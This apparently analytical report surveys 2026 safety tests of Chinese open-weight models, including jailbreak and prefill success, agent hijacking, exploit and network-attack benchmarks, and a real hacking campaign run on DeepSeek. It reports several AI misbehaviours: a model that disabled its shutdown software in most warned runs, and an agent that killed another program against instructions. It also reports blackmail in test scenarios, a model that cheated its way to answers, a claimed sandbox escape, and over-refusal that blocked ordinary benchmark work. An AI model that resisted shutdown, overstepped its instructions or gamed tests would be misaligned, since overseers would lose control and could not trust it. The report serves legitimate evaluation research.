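The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies rather than models, gave DeepSeek a failing grade, along with xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. The grade is only weak evidence of little testing before release, because a company can also lose marks for publishing little.

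Successive versions of a model probably share weaknesses because the developer reuses much of the training data and methods. If V4 Pro's refusal training resembled V3.2's, a jailbreak that worked on V3.2 had a good chance of working on V4 Pro. Outsiders can therefore keep every published jailbreak and try them all on each new version the day it comes out.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, recommends re-testing a model after any material change instead of relying on earlier safety results. These changes include new training data, new methods in the later stages of training, new abilities as an agent and a different form of release, so a new generation like V4 would surely qualify. The framework doesn't list the publication of a new jailbreak, although that can suddenly make an unchanged model less safe.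 The reassessment that the Chinese filing requires after an important update would probably miss a new jailbreak too, since it includes no jailbreak test.

DeepSeek can fix the jailbreak vulnerability on its own API, but not in copies of the weights, which were already public in April, when CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers. If DeepSeek publishes a corrected version, each company that runs V4 Pro has to notice it, download it, check that its own products still work and then switch. According to the framework, nothing guarantees that they will. An attacker can also keep using the old weights, on which the jailbreak still works.

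An unfixed jailbreak also becomes more useful to attackers as the model improves. The text that drew harmful answers from V3.2 now draws them from a more capable model. According to the framework, R1's better reasoning likewise made misuse more practical because its refusals remained easy to get past.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 suggests one way to catch such flaws before a model's weights are public. According to the framework, Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If DeepSeek had offered V4 Pro only through its API for a few weeks, FAR.AI or another group could have found the jailbreak while DeepSeek could still fix it for every user. However, this is Z.ai's own account of its release, and the order of the steps doesn't show how hard its partners tried to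 break the model.

### Fangcun AI's shutdown tests

The framework deliberately leaves out loss of control, meaning AI systems acting in ways their operators cannot direct or stop. According to the framework, there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. The risk still applies to open-weight models, and it was the main subject of Fangcun's 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026.

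The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several scenarios, including some that involved blackmail or gave the agent potentially dangerous tools. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, it also matched or nearly matched leading closed models in several areas.

The results of the shutdown tests were more mixed. In 39% of tests where the agent was warned only that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software meant to shut it down. When it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. The model probably treats a shutdown as another obstacle to finishing its task unless told otherwise. Fangcun's researchers offer a similar explanation, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

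On this reading, operators can remove most of the risk with one clear instruction. But a rate of 2% would still mean about 20 failures in every 1,000 shutdowns. Clear instructions also evidently don't always work when they get in the way of the job. In a separate long task, the agent stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A model that notices this may behave better than usual, so the real rates would be higher. Or it might treat the test as a puzzle without consequences and do things it wouldn't do in a real office. The fall from 39% to 2% is more reliable than either figure alone, because any such effect probably applied to both sets of tests.

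DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing power or private access. Fangcun used the public API from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek didn't release the model until 17 October, so the earlier runs presumably used older V4 models for comparison. Reuters calls the report an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun has a commercial interest, since it also develops products related to these safety problems.

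Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, told Global Times, a state newspaper, that the problems his company found were common to today's large models and not specific to DeepSeek. Global Times also notes that open weights give outside researchers more to examine than closed models do. Fangcun didn't use that advantage because it tested the model through an API, which shows a tester only what the model writes and does.

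Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, argues that an agent can do harm at any point in its work, and that training can't prevent all of it. He wants external monitoring and protection while the model runs. As with agent hijacking, most companies have good reason to add these safeguards, since they would suffer the damage.

### Concordia AI's risk scores

FAR.AI and Fangcun each examined one model closely, while Concordia AI compares many models on the same benchmarks. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with a report for the third quarter of 2025, and *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the results. The platform covered 15 developers worldwide and four kinds of risk: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and also reports a risk index.

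| Benchmark | What it tests | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
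| StrongREJECT | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |

The two biology tests give such different results that a developer could look much better by choosing one over the other. On StrongREJECT, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80, not DeepSeek or Qwen.

The risk index for DeepSeek and Qwen rose early in the year the report covers and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. Capability scores in hacking and biology were climbing across the field at the time, so better refusals are the more likely reason for the fall. Concordia found open-weight models about as safe as closed ones overall, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. These tests cover refusals and jailbreaks, so they don't show what a user could do by editing the weights.

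A report announced on 29 May in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, found that by the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. On 11 May, FAR.AI had published its near-total success against V4 Pro. Both findings can be correct, because a score across many jailbreak methods can hide a severe weakness to one of them. If a model always resists 30 of the 31 methods and always fails against the last, a plain average gives it about 97 out of 100, but an attacker who knows the right method will succeed every time.

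Concordia's 12 August update reported risk indices several times higher, with multiple models past a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so changes in the method may explain part of the increase. Concordia is independent of DeepSeek, but it has worked closely with Z.ai, a DeepSeek competitor, on the open-weight framework.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese testers

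In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory apply a different method, based on a general framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings. A model below both lines is in the green zone and can be released routinely. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protection, and development or release should be suspended for a model in the red zone.

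A model's zone depends on more than its attack success rate. The analysis also considers what the model can do, who might cause harm with it and where people will run it, so a weak model that answers every request could still be green. The open-weight framework recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced user could get from it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves on release. It therefore sets a lower threshold for dangerous capability than for a hosted model. By that standard, V4 Pro's perfect record on direct requests would be very weak evidence of safety.

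*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another test suite, sets out a framework for evaluating frontier risks. It comes from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Several of the researchers also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. This suite and CHiSafetyBench, which China Unicom used to test R1, show that Chinese institutions now test for much more than the filing requires.

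CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, has also broadened its AI Safety Benchmark, which at first covered content, adversarial attacks and applications. Version 2.0, dated 10 February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China, which calls this version the most thorough overhaul of the benchmark so far.

CAICT has also tested DeepSeek-R1, jointly with Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. ChinAI reports that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which the testers called a new type of content security risk. DeepSeek had similarly found that R1's safety score on HarmBench rose when the company hid the model's reasoning. CAICT doesn't always name the models it criticises, though. It attributes one sharp rise in harmfulness only to "a domestic reasoning large model released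 in 2025", so readers can't tell whether that was R1, a Qwen model or another company's.

### Attackers who use DeepSeek

On 29 October 2026, CrowdStrike, the security company that found political triggers in R1's code, published evidence of actual misuse in a campaign by Vapor Panda, its name for a group with links to China. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, alongside a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person directed the agents in Mandarin.

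The campaign began on 17 October and reached more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) also reports about 140 compromised organisations, including cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had worked. CrowdStrike sells software that detects such attacks and recommends it among the remedies (National Law Review, *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*).

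CrowdStrike's findings are good evidence that a DeepSeek model did offensive work for real attackers, and that any refusals it gave did not stop them. But they provide little evidence of how the safeguards failed, or whether they were triggered at all. FAR.AI showed only that V4 Pro would agree to such work in a test.

The press accounts don't name the DeepSeek version or establish whether the attackers used DeepSeek's API, where the company could have noticed them, or a private copy. V4.1 Flash-1017 came out on the day the campaign began, but that is no reason to think the attackers used that version. Ding and Anderson report that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change the settings, and that DeepSeek's are particularly popular.

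It is also unclear whether the attackers needed a jailbreak. ARTEX works like a tool for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems. Many steps of a real intrusion look the same as steps in an authorised test, and ARTEX splits the work into small tasks. A model could carry out many of these tasks without detecting that they are part of a crime, much as it can fail to detect the purpose of a multi-turn attack.

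CrowdStrike sees attacks that took place, not the ones a model refused to help with, so its findings can't be used to calculate an attack success rate or rank models. ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Deepwatch, another security company, described a campaign against government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which suspected Chinese state hackers used V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code, an American product with Anthropic's safeguards in place, to carry out commands.

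Attackers may prefer DeepSeek for its price. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion input tokens. At the prices CAISI lists for V4 Pro, those tokens would cost about $2,400 if none were cached. But agents resend most of the same text with every step, and DeepSeek charges far less for text still cached on its servers. If all the input were cached, it would cost about $20, compared with $105 for GPT-5.4 mini. The actual input cost would be between $20 and $2,400, and output would cost extra. The attackers may also have used a different DeepSeek model.

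CAISI gave V4 Pro a budget of 1 million tokens in its capture-the-flag test, where the model scored 32%. The attackers' agents used over a thousand times as many, with a person to steer them when they got stuck. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because CAISI weights its tokens and a single challenge is a much smaller job than a whole intrusion. But a model eight months behind the frontier can do a good deal of damage under the attackers' conditions, so the 32% score shouldn't be taken as an upper limit on V4 Pro's hacking ability.

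## Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in summer 2026

Vapor Panda's agents split their intrusions into small technical tasks. CAISI's page on V4 Pro doesn't cover whether a model would refuse such work, but its next assessment, of GLM-5.2, does. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. In separate tests, the model refused most malicious questions about hacking but none of the hacking work it was asked to carry out itself. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. Six days later, it published a joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI.

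### CAISI's set-up

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and with GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The American models had their filters on except in the capability tests, and the Chinese models had no filters. CAISI tested only models with their trained refusals intact, not abliterated copies.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with its weights stored at lower precision because Z.ai itself seems to serve the model that way. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own scores on two public benchmarks, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the results.

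| Test | Material | Attack | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking questions | 30 single messages | None, then the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | None | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set | None, then a public jailbreak | Answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones |
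| Agent hijacking, public attacks | 4 malicious tasks, each hidden in 3 kinds of data | The best of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
| Agent hijacking, automated search | 1 malicious task hidden in 1 kind of data | Attacks developed for each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than the American closed ones |

### Malicious questions about hacking

The 30 questions were requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and other attack code, sabotage, and avoiding common defences. GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of them. No filter was running, so the refusals came from the model's weights.

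GLM-5.2's low compliance rate is a stronger result than it may seem, because it is the score of the best of 30 jailbreaks, which includes some luck. If a model complied 10% of the time with every jailbreak and each try were independent, the luckiest of the 30 would typically succeed on six or seven questions, about double the true rate.

The best jailbreak also tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, as measured by CAISI's count of checklist keywords. A jailbreak could lower this count by making the request look more suspicious, so that the model refuses more briefly. It could also fill much of a compliant answer with irrelevant material, such as role-play. CAISI doesn't establish which happened.

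Nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking tasks. The source was Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security. Forum talk is weak evidence, since people may exaggerate or count any useful answer as a jailbreak. But it doesn't contradict CAISI's result. CAISI sent public jailbreaks as ordinary messages and didn't try prefill attacks, which had worked well on Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7 in FAR.AI's study. Hackers who wanted help with technical work may also have needed no jailbreak.

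### Ten exploit tasks

For the second hacking test, CAISI used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark contains 41 vulnerabilities found after 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. It must then build the most powerful exploit it can, using tools to write code, run it and read the results.

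CAISI recorded how many messages each model completed, on average, before it or its filters refused to continue, with a limit of 300 messages per task. GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 3,000 messages in total.

Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused 30% of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 3% of the time. Later tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, also found that safeguards did not stop this kind of work, so the result probably isn't due to chance.

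This result is also less damning than failing the 30 questions would be, because a security engineer might build an exploit to find out how serious a flaw is and how urgently customers need the patch. CAISI accordingly concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards "do not fully prevent assistance with cyber offense tasks" when nobody presents the work as malicious.

### Refusing the question and doing the work

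GLM-5.2's seemingly contradictory behaviour can be explained by how refusal training works. Developers train the model on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and it learns to tell them apart by whatever features distinguish the two groups, rather than learning a rule against helping hackers. The clearest feature of a harmful request is often its stated purpose.

CAISI's 30 questions all had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, while the exploit tasks have no named victim. One person might ask for a program to break into a hospital's computers, and another might supply a flawed program with its patch and ask how far the flaw can be exploited. Nearly the same code might answer both requests, but only the first contains an obvious reason to refuse.

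The form of the work may also affect whether a model refuses. When a model answers a question, it usually decides whether to refuse at the start of its reply. An agent writes a short command, reads an error message, corrects the command and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. Most of these steps look like ordinary debugging, and each follows a long record of steps the model has already carried out. Multi-turn attacks exploit the same weakness. Refusals trained mainly on single questions may not carry over to agent work.

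CAISI's tests can't show which explanation matters more, because the exploit tasks differed from the questions in both purpose and form. A tester could separate the two explanations by stating a criminal purpose at the start of the exploit tasks or by removing it from the questions.

Anthropic's September test of GLM-5.3 is similar to the second of these. According to the Swedish report *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, published by Realtid, GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests but agreed to 64% of them when they came with a misleading cover story. The stated purpose alone therefore seems to have a large effect. Anthropic sells competing closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are easy to misuse, but its finding fits CAISI's result for the older model.

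A model trained to refuse all exploit work would also refuse to help people who repair software. A hosted service can instead check who its customers are and give trusted defenders more access. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer can't check who is using a downloaded copy, so it has to choose one level of caution for everyone. Users who find that level too strict can remove the refusals.

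The Chinese filing would miss the failure on the exploit tasks, because none of its tests gives the model tools.

### SaferAI's test

SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, also evaluated GLM-5.2. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which involve knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

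SaferAI's hacking result agrees with CAISI's exploit test. The biology results seem to conflict, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did block some sensitive questions. But a set of dual-use tasks can include many that a careful model should help with, so the two tests may have used different standards for what a model should refuse.

The result for Claude shows a drawback of strict safeguards. If the benchmark resembles real defensive work, a company using Claude Opus 4.7 for that work would have met the same refusals as SaferAI. The refusals also prevented SaferAI from measuring the model's full ability. CAISI avoided this problem by testing the American models with their filters off, which most outside testers can't do.

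SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". This is a fair point about criminals choosing a model, since a stronger model that refuses the job may be less useful to them than a weaker one that does it. But criminals can also jailbreak hosted models or hide their purpose, so an American model's refusals don't eliminate the risk from it.

### Sensitive biology questions

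GLM-5.2 differed most clearly from the American models on CAISI's biology questions, which it answered much more often and in more detail. It answered them less often than the other two Chinese open-weight models did. As with hacking, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

At least some of the gap with the American models may come from those models' filters, which can include classifiers built to catch dangerous biology questions.

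CAISI describes these questions as "sensitive", whereas its hacking questions had a plainly malicious purpose. A vaccine researcher might have good reason to ask some of the sensitive questions, so answering one is not always a failure. A model that refused them all would be of little use to many biologists.

CAISI didn't check the answers for accuracy, but its capability tests give some indirect evidence. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, while the American models scored 79 to 83%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4%, slightly higher than Opus 4.8. A model with these scores probably answers most biology questions correctly, but neither benchmark covers weapons.

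### Agent hijacking

GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking. None of the 31 public attacks worked on it, although CAISI had chosen the most effective one for each malicious task and hiding place. In CAISI's 2025 report, agents built on R1-0528 were much easier to hijack than those built on American models. The two reports used different attacks, so the size of the improvement can't be calculated, but GLM-5.2's result shows that an open-weight model can resist known attacks without a filter.

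Companies that download GLM-5.2 will probably leave this resistance in place, since they would be the victims of a hijacking.

An attacker can still download GLM-5.2 and try as many attacks as they like on their own copy before sending one to a company that uses the model. CAISI ran a similar automated search, in which a program wrote attacks tailored to each model and tested them one at a time, in five independent runs. The program needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack the other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the American closed models, which had their filters on.

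The zero result therefore applies only to published attacks. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on some of these attacks or similar ones, in which case the test would partly measure memorization of old attacks, not just resistance to new ones. The automated search is better evidence of resistance to new attacks, but it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

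Moonshot released K3 through hosted access on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July and covers only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI ran a limited set of tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they kept the American models' filters off.

One test was the full set of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the institutes' results with more exact ExploitBench scores reported by The Decoder.

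| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

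The ExploitBench score measures partial progress. The benchmark divides an exploit into 16 stages or abilities, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of these that the model achieves across all tasks. K3 could therefore score 32.2% without ever reaching the most serious stage.

Kimi K3's complete attack on The Last Ones is more worrying, even though it succeeded in only one of ten runs. The exact 95% interval for K3's success rate is below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, but someone with a private copy of the model pays only for the computing.

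Real networks should be harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to cases where an attacker already has access to a small, weakly defended network and tells the model to attack it.

K3's safeguards didn't stop the exploit work or the network attack. This goes somewhat further than CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, because exploit tasks resemble ordinary security research, while moving from machine to machine through a company's network looks more like a crime. But companies also pay specialists to do this, and the institutes don't report how they described the exercise to K3. They also ran no test like CAISI's 30 malicious questions, so their results don't show whether K3 would have refused a request with an openly criminal purpose.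 The August claim that K3 had left a UK AISI sandbox, reported by The Straits Times, doesn't show this either, because it concerns containment.

### How far behind the American models

CAISI's 2026 assessments express a model's ability partly as a date. They place GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, four months earlier. CAISI gets such estimates from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who have sat different papers. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

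*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results. On its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance.

The estimate for K3 is less certain than the others because it depends on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench scores also vary between the two government reports, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24.4% in the joint test. That 3-point gap is large compared with the standard error of 0.9 points that CAISI gives for its figure, so the institutes probably changed something in the set-up.

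The choice of American models matters much more. The best one in CAISI's assessment was Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted-access model, at 57.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. The joint test compared K3 with "the most recent" models, which averaged 76.2%. K3's 32.2% is less than half of that, but only about six points below the earlier score for Opus 4.8, which was already public.

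UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own tests and estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap for GLM-5.2 falls within the four-to-seven-month range.

The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking could come from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 this way on an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few good exploits. If this is right, filters on American services also limit what competitors can copy from them. But the accusation is unproven, and K3 may have had less practice at writing exploits. Z.ai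 gave GLM-5.3 such practice in controlled environments. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Whether the tests changed anything

Moonshot had four days' notice of the joint test's result before the planned release date. That would have been very little time to retrain and test a model of this size, but the company could have postponed the release to strengthen K3's refusals. It published the weights, and the institutes' page, updated on 12 August, records no change to the safeguards.

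Moonshot was not obliged to respond, since the institutes have no power over a Chinese company's release and their finding didn't mean the model had missed any pass mark in the filing. Better refusals would have done little to stop someone with a copy of the weights, as CAISI had just warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Moonshot later removed hacking material from part of K3.1 Pro's training, which addresses the model's hacking ability rather than its refusals. The company may have been responding to the government tests, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

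On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls. In October, the AI security firm Irregular reported that it had given the released version 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks, each with several stages that depended on one another. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. In August, K3 had been the first open-weight model to complete any of the firm's scenarios.

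The leading American models were still well ahead. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though in a separate assessment that was not identical.

Irregular also found that capability scores may partly reflect memorisation. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model had often memorised the original code, and this contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In other tests, GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code even after Irregular had forbidden it. Models may also know some of the code in ExploitBench, because V8 is open source. Memory is less useful for finding the flaw there, because models receive the patch, but a model that had seen a published exploit for the flaw would have an advantage.

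After two weeks of extra work by Z.ai, GLM-5.3 evidently still didn't refuse offensive tasks as an agent. Anthropic's test suggests that it did refuse openly harmful requests, so it had the same gap that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 in July.

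## Whether the results come from Chinese assessment or from open weights

Most of the Chinese models in these tests had a gap in their safeguards, as GLM-5.3 did with hacking work. There are four possible explanations. The filing may not cover the risks that outsiders test. It may be based on a filtered service, while outsiders test the weights. Open-weight models from any country may have such gaps. Or developers under the same rules may put very different amounts of work into safeguards. Each would lead to a different pattern of results, but only some of the tests are similar enough to show which pattern holds.

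### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main safeguard tests, along with DeepSeek's own test of R1 and FAR.AI's test of closed models. A dash marks an unclear detail.

| Model | Tester | Run as | Requests | Attack | Grader | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cisco, January 2025 | – | 50 | Automated search for jailbreaks | Software, checked by people | Five American models |
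| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, 2025 | Weights, with and without a filter | 1,120 | None, then ready-made jailbreaks | GPT-4o | V3, Qwen2.5, three American closed models |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI, September 2025 | Weights (probably) | – | One common jailbreak | – | Two other DeepSeek models, four American models |
| Qwen3-32B | Cisco, November 2025 | – | 1,024 single prompts; 96 aims for conversations | Single-turn and multi-turn | GPT-3.5 Turbo (conversations) | Seven other open-weight models |
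| 50 open-weight models | FAR.AI, February 2026 | Weights | 179 | None, then prefill | Two filter models | One another |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | FAR.AI, May 2026 | DeepSeek's API | – | None, then two jailbreaks and a prefill attack | – | None |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Weights | 30 hacking questions; 10 exploit tasks | None, then the best of 30 public jailbreaks (questions only) | Models (questions) | V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, four American closed models |
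| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Hosted | 41 exploit tasks; 10 network attacks | None | Stages completed | GLM-5.2, American closed models |
| Kimi K3 | Anzen Research, August 2026 | Moonshot's service; weights on another host | 313 harmful requests, plus other sets | Fixed prompts | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | V4 Pro, two American closed models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | FAR.AI, November 2026 | – | At least 286 answers | None, then prefill | – | – |
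| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Hosted | – | 1,500 combined jailbreaks | Software, checked against people's labels | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |

Results within one row are the safest to compare, but even those can come from different set-ups. In CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models, for example, the filters differed. CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and K2.6 is better evidence about refusal training, because all three ran without added filters. FAR.AI's prefill study is also a fair comparison in this respect, because it used the bare weights of every model.

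Percentages from different rows can't be ranked against each other, as V4 Pro shows. In Anzen's audit, Agarwal scored it at 0.032 on StrongREJECT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.203. Lower is safer, so the DeepSeek model looked much safer than the American one. Yet each of FAR.AI's three attacks on V4 Pro succeeded more than 99% of the time overall. Agarwal describes the StrongREJECT prompts as adversarial, but the appendix lists 313 of them, the same number as the malicious requests in the public collection. He probably tested something close to direct requests, which V4 Pro also refused in FAR.AI's test.

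### Risks that the filing leaves out

If gaps in China's filing system cause the failures, Chinese models should do well on the subjects the system tests and badly on those it omits. Models developed outside the system should show a different pattern.

R1 fits the first prediction quite well. It declined nearly all the risky questions on political values in China Unicom's test but hardly resisted jailbreaks. Later models fit less well. CBRN weapons are not among the filing's 31 risks, yet V4 Pro refused every direct request about them. The filing also has no hijacking test, but none of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The developers of these later models evidently trained them for some risks that Chinese assessors were not required to ask about.

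The evidence fits the second prediction less well. In Cisco's comparison of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against the French and American models from Mistral and Meta than against Qwen3-32B. A model can therefore be this vulnerable to multi-turn attacks without a Chinese assessment having contributed.

The gaps in the filing better explain why nobody stopped the releases, since a regulator that doesn't ask for jailbreak results has no bad result to act on. The tests in the table can't show whether a compulsory jailbreak test would have produced stronger models.

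### Filtered services and bare weights

The filing may instead approve a service with its filters on, while outsiders test the weights without them. If so, the same model should look safe with the filters and unsafe without them. DeepSeek's test of R1 closely fits this prediction, as the model gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of jailbroken questions with the filter and 85.9% without it.

In August 2026, Anzen Research, which publishes independent safety audits, similarly compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with the official weights hosted by Together, another hosting company. The two setups differed in their reasoning setting as well as the filter. Each test used a single message and no tools.

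| Test | Moonshot's service (filter, reasoning) | Weights at Together (neither) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Blackmail in an invented office scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grading |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |
| Honesty score under pressure to lie | 0.94 | 0.508 |

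The differences are large, but reasoning alone can have an effect this large. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, turning on reasoning in the closed model Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks roughly in half, by more than 40 percentage points.

The refusal figures are the easiest to interpret. Moonshot's service returned empty replies to most of the harmless requests it "refused" and to 93.1% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions. A model that refuses a request normally writes a refusal, so Agarwal is probably right to blame the filter, although a technical fault could also produce blanks. Blanks could also distort other results. For example, if the honesty test doesn't count an empty reply as a lie, a filter that blocks many questions makes the model look more honest.

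Another problem with the blackmail figures is that K3 often recognised the scenario as a test. In a sample of 100 records of its reasoning, it named the published test in 42 and mentioned Anthropic, whose researchers had written about the test, in 53. K3 may have behaved better because it knew what the testers were looking for. But recognition probably explains little of the gap between the two set-ups, because it was very common in both. Agarwal found it in all 100 of the records he read himself, which apparently came from Moonshot's service, and the audit's figure for the blackmail test at Together was 91%.

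Some of the audit's numbers also need checking. It reports 250 unsafe requests, but no whole number of answers out of 250 gives 86.5%. The appendix gives different refusal figures from the main text. It also describes the 22% and 26% for blackmail as the gap between the two set-ups, while the main text gives both for the weights alone. Most of the logs are public, so others can check these discrepancies, but K3's individual answers to the knowledge questions are missing. Agarwal asked Moonshot for a response on 6 August, four days before the audit's date, and had not received one when the audit appeared.

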